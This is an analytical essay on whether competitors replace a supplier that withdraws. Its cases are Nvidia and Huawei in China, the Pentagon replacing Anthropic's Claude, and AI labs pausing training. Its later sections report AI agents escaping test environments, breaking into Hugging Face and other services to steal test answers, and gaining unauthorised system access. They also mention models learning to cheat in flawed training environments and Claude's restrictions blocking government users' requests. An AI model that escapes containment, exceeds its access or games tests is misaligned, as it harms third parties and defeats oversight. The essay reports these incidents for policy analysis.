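Chinese companies have also obtained Nvidia chips despite the rules. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is at least 750,000 to a million chips. At $30,000 each, the $2.4 billion in licensed sales would be only about 80,000 chips.

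*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Megaspeed, a cloud computing firm in Singapore, faces a criminal investigation over allegations that it diverted restricted chips to China. The United States put it on a trade blacklist on 23 November. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

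Other chips went to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that such sales have needed a licence since 2023. But in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a broader set of rules, and some sellers apparently took this as permission to sell without a licence. According to investingLive (2026), one unnamed industry source thought that hundreds of thousands of chips may have been exported before the Bureau issued a clarification a year later, though this is weak evidence for such a large number.

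Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, though an export lawyer it cites says the training may have happened in data centres outside China. The use of these chips raises the substitution rate for computing power, but it is evidence against Nvidia's claim about Huawei, because developers would have little reason to pay smugglers or rent computers in Malaysia if they could buy enough equally good chips at home.

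### What the checklist predicts

Most of the seven answers point to weak substitution at first. Rivals have little spare capacity because only a few companies can make such advanced chips, and the specialised memory they need is scarce. The product is far from standard, so Chinese developers who switch have to rewrite software they built for Nvidia's chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced manufacturing machines, and it cannot sell them to China. Other American chip designers have to obey the same rules as Nvidia, so they cannot take over its sales.

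The remaining conditions favour Huawei in the long run. It designs its own chips, so it could keep improving them if Nvidia left China for good. Beijing is willing to subsidise the industry and push developers to switch, and the shortage guarantees customers for anyone who can make a passable chip. Frequent changes in American policy also give Chinese companies good reason to support a domestic supplier, even in years when Nvidia is allowed to sell, because they cannot tell whether next year's chips will arrive. Analysts quoted in *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift over China* (2026) expect Congress to push for tighter controls in 2027, while the White House tries to keep relations with Beijing steady.

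| Horizon | Prediction | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The first year | Huawei replaces less than a quarter of the lost computing power, and smuggling remains profitable | Chinese developers train their best models on Huawei chips without delay and stop paying extra for Nvidia's |
| Two to five years | Substitution is partial and rising | Chinese factories match the lost supply within two years, or their output has barely grown after five |
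| Ten years or more | Substitution is close to full within China, and above 1 if Huawei takes many customers abroad | Chinese chips are still several generations behind, or Beijing goes back to buying American ones |

The prediction for the first year is the most secure, because nobody can build an advanced chip factory in that time. But it covers only Huawei, and total substitution could be much higher if smugglers and overseas data centres find ways around the November rule. The ten-year prediction is little more than a guess, because it depends on whether Chinese engineers can build their own version of ASML's machines.

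To judge substitution, we can check whether Huawei's output grows faster than it had planned before November 2026, and whether Chinese developers' total computing power keeps pace with that of developers elsewhere. These are better tests than rising sales at Huawei, which would probably have risen even without the American rules. If the price of smuggled chips also stays well above the price in the United States, buyers still regard Huawei's chips as a poor replacement.

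## When an AI lab refuses a customer

It will take years to find out how much of Nvidia's computing power Huawei can replace, but a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, partly answered a similar question in about seven months. At the start of 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the department's classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department replaced Claude with competitors' models.

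### The refusal and the removal

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The software company Palantir built it into the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited the two disputed uses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

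In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He told its representatives that he had many other vendors to choose from, none of which had raised such concerns. This was the substitution claim, made here by the buyer instead of the seller. If Anthropic still refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a company from military contracts and that Congress had created with foreign adversaries in mind. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic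 to supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat is hard to reconcile with his claim about other vendors, since a buyer with equally good alternatives would not need to force Anthropic to sell.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Defense Department and others that relied on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day. Within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, said it had agreed to supply models for classified systems (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*). On 5 March the Defense Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September.

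Installing the replacements took much longer than signing the first contract. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reports that in July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He told reporters that all the work on Palantir's platform had moved "months ago", according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

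The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, later than planned because so many systems contained Claude (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The exact date it stopped is uncertain. Several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude at the beginning of October, including for operations against Iran (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Michael's statement about Palantir could still be true if the military was using Claude in other systems.

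### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks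 the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

Whatever the outcome, Anthropic is unlikely to get its old position back through the courts. The California judge wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier, and an earlier injunction in the same case expressly allowed the department to move to other companies.

The case also raised the question of whether the replacements were any safer for the government. At a hearing in May, one of the appeals judges called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude's opacity made it no riskier than any other such model. By that account, the department did not reduce this risk by replacing Claude with several other models.

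### Access and time

Hegseth was right that other companies could supply a capable model. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview that by October the department was using models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (described in Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Counting only access to a capable model, the substitution rate was close to 1 after seven months.

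Seven months is still a long time to replace software when finished alternatives exist. *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in Scientific American, cites a source close to Palantir who said that swapping the models was simple, but rebuilding what people had attached to Claude and getting each replacement through security reviews was slow. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon could take months. She also worried that staff who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes would miss those of a new model.

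Buyers who depended less on Claude had an easier time. The Treasury removed Claude within a week, though it may not have replaced it. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not rely on a single supplier for any part of its work.

The department kept using Claude while it installed the other models, so its experience doesn't show how low the substitution rate would have been in the first weeks after a sudden loss. If it had lost Claude on 27 February and replaced it no faster, it would have gone without the equivalent of three and a half months of Claude's work. This estimate assumes that the work moved to the other models at a steady pace from that day, reaching 90% on 10 September and 100% on 5 October. It is probably too high, because the department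 would presumably have hurried in an emergency.

Anthropic could not have caused such a gap by switching Claude off. The California court found it undisputed that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Anthropic had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A lab that stops serving such a customer can withhold its next model and its support, but the old model keeps working, so the customer loses little at first and more as newer models appear elsewhere.

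### Did the department lose any quality?

Before the break, a senior official told Axios that competing models "are just behind" in specialised government applications (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*). By September, Michael was saying that military users of Palantir's platform liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. A month later, Sankar said the replacement had not affected operations.

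Both men have an interest in saying so. Michael was defending a decision he had helped make. Palantir sells software to the department, and Sankar said in the same interview that customers' ability to choose and switch models was driving his company's commercial growth. Neither cited a test of the old and new models on the same work.

Michael's comparison may also have been unfair to Claude, because the department's staff were probably comparing recent versions of ChatGPT with an older version of Claude. An installed model does not improve, and the department had little reason to install new versions from a company it was removing. To measure the loss, we would have to compare the replacements with the Claude model the department would have had by September if the two sides had agreed.

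Some evidence suggests that the government still wanted Anthropic's best work. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The California ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos that month. The agency would have had little reason to do this during the phase-out if another company's model had been just as good for the purpose.

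An unnamed official told Vincent that with Claude at home he or she could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, which could not connect to an inbox or run agents. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because Claude would probably have been slow on that platform too.

Some of the replacements may even have been better from the department's point of view, because they refused fewer requests. The appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One of these incidents, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

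### The terms the replacement accepted

If Anthropic wanted only to keep its own product out of surveillance and autonomous weapons, it succeeded. If it wanted to keep AI out of them, the result depends on what its competitors agreed to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company's agreement contained the same two limits that the department had refused to accept from Anthropic. The two sets of terms, as reported at the time, were:

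| | Anthropic's final position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Broad military use, with two exceptions | "Any lawful purpose" |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Explicitly prohibited | Limited, according to Altman; OpenAI later added further protections |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Explicitly prohibited | Limited, according to Altman |
| High-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems | No separate prohibition | Prohibited, according to OpenAI |
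| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, OpenAI's own safety software, delivery through the cloud and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

On a favourable reading, OpenAI obtained the same protection in a better way. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so it had to trust the department to keep its word. OpenAI said it would run its models in the cloud, where its software and staff could block forbidden uses. It also asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. If this reading is right, the department replaced Claude without gaining permission for anything Anthropic had refused.

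The sceptical reading starts with the words "any lawful purpose". Kahn suggests that the limits may only restate existing surveillance law and the military policy that humans must exercise "appropriate levels" of judgement over lethal force. If so, they would not address Amodei's main worry about surveillance, that the law permits too much, and the government could change its policy on weapons. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he later apologised for the memo, which had also attacked OpenAI's behaviour.

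The department rejected one company's limits and accepted the other's on the same day, which seems to support the sceptics, though it may have had other reasons for its choice. The California judge concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its public criticism. She also pointed out that Michael was still exchanging draft contracts with Amodei on 4 March, when he wrote that they were "very close". If they were, the difference between an acceptable clause and an unacceptable one may have been small.

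OpenAI also added protections against surveillance after the deal, when Altman faced a backlash from the public and his own staff. He admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Anthropic's refusal probably contributed to the change, since it had made the two limits well known and given OpenAI's critics something to compare the deal with. A refusal can therefore improve the terms on which a competitor takes over, even if it doesn't stop the competitor from doing so.

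OpenAI's contract is only one of several, however. Hegseth had ordered in January that every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use", and Sankar says that people building applications on Palantir's platform can choose among the models. If three suppliers prohibit a use and a fourth allows it, the department can give that work to the fourth, unless the fourth's model is too poor for the job. Open-weight models make this easier, because the department can run them on its own computers without a supplier watching. It is not publicly known whether the department has used any of the replacements for either of the purposes Anthropic refused.

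### How far the result applies to other labs

Anthropic wanted to keep the customer but lost it over two clauses, so the case shows what happens when a powerful buyer expels a supplier and gives itself six months to replace it. A lab that chose to leave a satisfied customer might face more resistance. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that the government might try to stop a supplier it considered essential from leaving.

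The department also changed its own policy. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any one company could fall behind. So some of the work would probably have moved to OpenAI, Google or xAI even if Anthropic had accepted every term. The next supplier to refuse will be easier to replace, because the department now has approved models from several others already installed, and the substitution rate might be near 1 within weeks.

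Other labs may not follow Anthropic's example. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported the company in court, and more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the break. But Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures, if they stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, while its defence contract was worth at most $200 million. Trade associations for government contractors said their members feared similar treatment. Punishment on that scale makes the remaining suppliers more likely to accept the buyer's terms.

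Rivals could replace Claude quickly because they had already built comparable models. We can't infer from this one customer's case how quickly they would have built those models if a leading lab had stopped developing its own.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from an earlier stage of the same military programme was closer to voluntary. The Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to use machine learning to find objects in drone footage, and hired Google to help. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. That June, the company told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

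The department continued the project with other contractors. By the end of 2019, the press was reporting that Palantir had taken over Google's work. These reports came 18 months after Google's announcement and about nine months after its contract ended, but the handover may have happened earlier. Google had given long notice and worked until the contract expired, so the department had time to prepare. Few large competitors joined the refusal. Microsoft and Amazon said publicly in 2018 that they would keep working for the military.

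Palantir was also a more committed supplier than Google had been. Military and intelligence work was central to its business, and it did not have to fear a staff revolt like Google's. Project Maven grew from an experiment with drone footage into the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of intelligence and helps officers plan strikes. Some of that growth would probably have happened with Google too. Google was a world leader in image recognition in 2018, so its departure may have slowed the project at first.

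In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. That December its Gemini model was the first on GenAI.mil. Axios reported that by February 2026 Google had agreed to remove its usual safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. When the military removed Claude from its classified systems later that year, Google was among the companies that replaced it.

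## When an AI lab slows down or leaves the frontier

The Defense Department could replace Claude within months because rival labs had already built comparable models. If a leading lab stopped building new models, others would have to make up for its lost contribution to AI progress. No leading lab has stopped all of that work for safety reasons, so the evidence comes from the gaps between competing models and from a few short, partial pauses in 2026.

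### What the labs claim

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while more careful companies could no longer do safety research or work for the public good. Anthropic kept this argument in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

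Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote already allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent ones. They had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

Employees of several labs made a related argument in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. Willison (2026) puts the number of signatures at 1,324. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the means to slow AI development, but they don't ask any company to slow down now. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they accept that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any lab from slowing down alone.

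Competitive pressure makes slowing down expensive for the lab, but that doesn't mean it would achieve nothing. A lab might lose half its customers by pausing and still delay a dangerous model by six months. The labs' argument also combines several claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | AI would advance just as fast without the lab | The most capable models arrive later |
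| Care | Whoever took the lead would take fewer precautions | The new leader is at least as careful |
| Influence | The lab would lose its say over safety practice and policy | The lab persuades more people by stopping than it did by staying |

Anthropic does not really defend the claim that other developers would move just as fast without it. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, it acknowledged that its work may help them build powerful systems sooner, in which case they would be slower without it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic wrote that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is". The company's case for continuing therefore rests mainly on care and influence.

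Felstead notes that every lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going, but they can't all be right. If the least careful lab left, any rival that took its place would be more careful. The leading labs are also hard to rank from outside, since models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests in 2026.

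The claim about influence is more plausible. Anthropic argues that it has to use safety methods in a competitive company to make them cheap and practical, and that building leading models gives it credibility with policymakers. But stopping could also bring influence. Williams and Freund argue that a real pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic considers the risks serious, and might have prompted governments or rivals to act. Nobody has tested which effect is larger, and Anthropic is poorly placed to judge because its revenue depends on staying at the frontier.

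### How far behind the followers are

The follower lag determines how long a leading lab could stop before someone overtook it. Anthropic's policy depends on this lag. The company promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that could do the work of large research teams, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, but the promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

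One way to estimate the lag is to compare the dates on which similar models appeared:

| First model | Later model of roughly similar ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4, March 2023 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 12 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-4, March 2023 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight), July 2024 | 16 months |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1 (Chinese, open-weight), January 2025 | 4 months |
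| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Under 4 months |

The lag seems to have shrunk, though four comparisons are too few to establish a trend and the advances were of different kinds. Matching GPT-4 required a much larger training run than most rivals could then afford. The advance behind o1 was a way of training models to reason at length before answering, which rivals could apply to models they already had.

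Release dates can also understate a lab's lead. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, seven months before releasing it, so its lead over a rival that released models immediately would have been longer than the table suggests. Labs still hold back their best models. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, that was more capable than anything it was selling, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A rival that matches the leader's latest product may still be a generation behind the leader's internal models.

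The best open-weight models are now Chinese and remain some months behind the strongest American models, although Axios reports that the gap is closing. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a lab that leaves the frontier can delay only capabilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

### What followers take from the leader

How fast a rival would go once there was nobody ahead of it depends on how much it has been copying.

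Anthropic's Risk Report lists several ways in which its work could speed up competitors. They can train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic forbids and tries to prevent. They can also benefit from leaked secrets, or study a new model to work out how Anthropic improved it. Anthropic also shows investors that models like Claude make money, and by reserving chips it encourages suppliers to build more. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on a later edition, that companies push harder when they are behind. He thinks Anthropic's lead has had this effect on OpenAI in particular.

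DeepSeek's R1, which followed OpenAI's o1, shows how much a follower can gain just from proof that an approach works. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and did not publish its training method. But it did announce that performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, and with more time to think. Researchers elsewhere then knew that the approach was worth a large investment. DeepSeek's engineers still had to find a method that worked, but they might not have put so much effort into the idea without OpenAI's result.

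These channels matter more to some competitors than to others. OpenAI and Anthropic both have thousands of skilled staff and huge computing budgets, and each has been ahead of the other at times. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement on 8 September 2026 that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. A company that can do this would keep advancing if Anthropic stopped. Labs with fewer chips have more reason to rely on distillation, so they would probably lose more if the leaders disappeared. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which suggests it considers the copying substantial, although it also has a commercial interest in stopping the practice.

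The effect on rivals also depends on how a lab withdraws. If it goes on developing models but keeps them secret, rivals cannot use the models' outputs, though the lab may still announce results that show them what is possible. A lab stops giving rivals any new help only if it stops developing new models, and even then they can use what it has already published.

### When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos

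Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to a closed group of partners, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The model could find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic wanted defenders to use it before attackers had anything similar. The company withdrew only from general sales and continued to develop stronger models.

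The clearest sign that a rival had caught up came in July. US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after finding that its capabilities resembled those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described a version of GPT-5.6 as newly released on 29 July, so OpenAI had matched Mythos Preview within 16 weeks. It may have done so earlier, because the officials were comparing GPT-5.6 with Mythos Preview's successors. However, their judgement is weaker evidence than tests of both companies' models on the same tasks would be.

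Anthropic began selling similar abilities more widely without waiting for a rival. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from the same training run. Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while selected partners could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. The government then suspended both for several weeks under export controls. The time the public waited for a model like Mythos therefore reflects Anthropic's and the government's decisions as well as the follower lag.

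An open-weight equivalent took longer. In comments on the July letter, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond was still warning that defenders had little time to prepare for open-weight versions of Mythos, so the open-weight lag was at least 16 weeks by then. OpenAI also wrote in its cybersecurity plan that such capabilities were unlikely to stay with a few American labs for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt.

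Anthropic's restriction did not keep such models from existing elsewhere, so it failed if that was the aim. If the aim was to give defenders time, up to 16 weeks may have been very valuable, because attackers cannot exploit a flaw that has already been repaired. The restriction also made distillation harder, but not impossible. A few contractors gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the records and thought the risk low, but Mowshowitz worried that someone might have used the access for distillation.

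### When OpenAI paused training

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services. OpenAI then slowed its own research. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it explained what had stopped:

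| Work at OpenAI | What happened |
|---|---|
| Experiments in which frontier models could run code or use online tools | Stopped at once, then resumed case by case under stricter controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stopped for two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Work on its next model, Astra, that did not meet new security rules | Much of it still on hold on 18 August |
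| Smaller training runs and safety tests | Continued |

OpenAI had another reason besides the break-in. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest danger level in its safety policy, and that it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

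OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after disclosing the break-in. The company said its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but outsiders cannot tell how much that work delayed Astra. The two-week pause may have delayed it by less than two weeks, because staff could do other work in the meantime.

The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. If its total computing power is fixed, monitoring takes 20 of every 120 units that used to go to research, a loss of about 17%. At that rate, the monitored work loses as much as it would if it stopped for two weeks in every 12. Rivals without such monitoring would have an advantage for as long as OpenAI kept it, unless better security also saved OpenAI from further accidents.

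Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, slowed down too. It disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August, but some remained on hold.

This looks like a negative substitution rate, but Anthropic also had its own accidents to deal with. After OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked its records and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack therefore probably did more to slow Anthropic than OpenAI's pause did. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some in the industry credited the July letter instead. This episode doesn't show how Anthropic would have responded if OpenAI had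 stopped on principle and Claude had caused no such incidents.

The episode does weaken the claim that any delay makes a lab fall behind. In April Anthropic had already frozen changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, because flaws in them were teaching models to cheat. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In August Mowshowitz still thought Anthropic probably had the most capable models in the world. Some of this work presumably improved the models, so it was not purely a sacrifice. Spending a month repairing training is also a much smaller step than leaving the frontier.

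OpenAI paused again in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links this pause to an internal research model that got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September. Pausing twice in one summer suggests that OpenAI found short pauses tolerable, at least after an accident.

### What a three-month lag implies

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of software tasks that models can complete in half of attempts, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. In June, Felstead wrote that METR had found this length to be doubling roughly every four months. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The example below uses the newer figure, and its longest delay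 would be about a month longer with the older one.

Suppose that a leading lab's models can do 24-hour tasks and that its nearest competitor is three months behind. At METR's rate, the competitor's models can do tasks of about 13.5 hours. The leader now stops for good. If the competitor has been working independently, it carries on at the same rate. If it has been copying, suppose it can still catch up to 24 hours using what the leader has published, but then takes twice as long over each doubling because it has to find its own way:

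| Task length | Reached if the leader continues | Reached by an independent competitor | Reached by a dependent competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Now | Month 3 | Month 3 |
| 48 hours | Month 3.6 | Month 6.6 | Month 10.2 |
| 96 hours | Month 7.2 | Month 10.2 | Month 17.4 |
| 192 hours | Month 10.8 | Month 13.8 | Month 24.6 |

Every advance arrives three months late if the competitor is independent. If the competitor is dependent, the delay starts at three months and grows by 3.6 months with each doubling of task length, reaching almost 14 months for 192-hour tasks.

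We can also express this as a substitution rate. If the leader had continued for a year, the frontier would have advanced by 3.3 doublings. In that year, an independent competitor would get 2.5 doublings beyond 24 hours, a rate of 0.75, and a dependent competitor would get 1.25, a rate of 0.38. After two years, the rates would be 0.88 and 0.44.

The assumption that the competitor's speed halves is only an illustration. If each doubling took 4.5 months instead of 7.2, the delay for 192-hour tasks would be 5.7 months. The calculation also omits any extra chips or staff the competitor might acquire.

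The effect of a temporary pause depends on whether the pause is shorter than the competitor's lag. If the leader stops for two months and its competitor is three months behind, the leader is still ahead when it resumes, so the frontier is delayed by two months. If the leader stops for six months, an independent competitor overtakes it after three, which limits the delay to three months. At METR's rate, a complete two-week stop by a leader would leave task lengths roughly 8% shorter than they would otherwise have been.

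This assumes that the pausing lab is in the lead. If Mowshowitz was right that Anthropic had the best models in August, OpenAI's pause could have delayed the world's most capable model only by reducing the pressure on Anthropic or depriving it of ideas.

### Where the departing lab's resources would go

A lab that merely pauses keeps its resources, but one that closes down releases them, and its rivals could use them to speed up.

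Labs rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. If a lab gave up those contracts while chips were scarce, those companies could rent the machines to another lab within weeks or months. Some of the machines would suit rivals less well, since chips designed by Google or Amazon need different software from Nvidia's. But if Anthropic is right that its orders encourage suppliers to expand, its departure would leave the industry with fewer new chips in later years.

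The staff could move quickly too. In March 2024 most of the employees of Inflection AI, a start-up that had raised $1.3 billion the year before to build frontier models, left for Microsoft. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its technology. Inflection had struggled commercially and its staff did not object to the work, so the case is a poor guide to a departure on principle. People who left a lab because they thought the work too dangerous would be less likely to do it for a competitor. But many of their colleagues might be willing to, and a team that moved together would keep more of its ability than one that split up.

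Customers could leave just as fast, as the Pentagon case showed, and their payments would then fund the rivals' research. A lab could slow this by continuing to sell its existing models, but that income would probably not last. In the example above, after six months an independent competitor's models would handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the leader's.

The effect on investment is the hardest to predict. Rivals would have a better chance of dominating the market, which might attract the money that had gone to the departing lab. But a profitable company that left because it considered the technology too dangerous might frighten investors away from the whole industry, or make them expect stricter regulation.

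A departing lab can influence some of this by keeping its chips for safety research or paying staff to stay and do that research. In the earlier model of a race, most of the delay disappeared when rivals absorbed half of the leader's capacity. A lab that wants to preserve the delay should therefore avoid selling everything to its nearest competitor.

### Whether other labs would follow

Restraint by one lab could also change what the others want to do. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made this argument after the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes him. Irving thinks it is irrational for anyone to work on making frontier models more capable, because the situation is very dangerous and one person or lab stopping makes it easier for the next to stop. He rejects the common comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing,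 whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped.

The disagreement turns on how each lab's work contributes to the danger. Suppose two labs each gain 10 if only they continue, 6 if both stop, 4 if both continue, and nothing if only the other continues. Then add an expected loss from a disaster, which harms both labs equally:

| Danger | If the other lab stops | If the other lab continues | Best choice |
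|---|---|---|---|
| None | Continue: 10; stop: 6 | Continue: 4; stop: 0 | Continue |
| A loss of 6 if anyone continues | Continue: 4; stop: 6 | Continue: −2; stop: −6 | Do whatever the other does |
| A loss of 6 for each lab that continues | Continue: 4; stop: 6 | Continue: −8; stop: −6 | Stop |

Without danger, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma. If a disaster is equally likely whether one lab or two continue, each lab wants to stop only if the other does, so each needs assurance that the other will stop. Irving's conclusion holds if each lab adds enough to the danger by itself. The last two rows therefore differ on the substitution claim, because a lab that believes its rival would cause the same disaster anyway has no safety reason to stop alone.

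Mowshowitz did not agree with Irving that labs had reached that point, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. Others doubt that one lab's example would persuade the rest. Felstead points out that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months, and none did. But no lab had set an example by stopping, so this shows only that an appeal failed.

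In Gan's model of competing labs, one lab's departure could also make the prize more attractive to those that remain. But if Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI was working harder because Anthropic was ahead, OpenAI would have less reason to hurry after Anthropic stopped, unless Google or another company replaced Anthropic as the leading rival.

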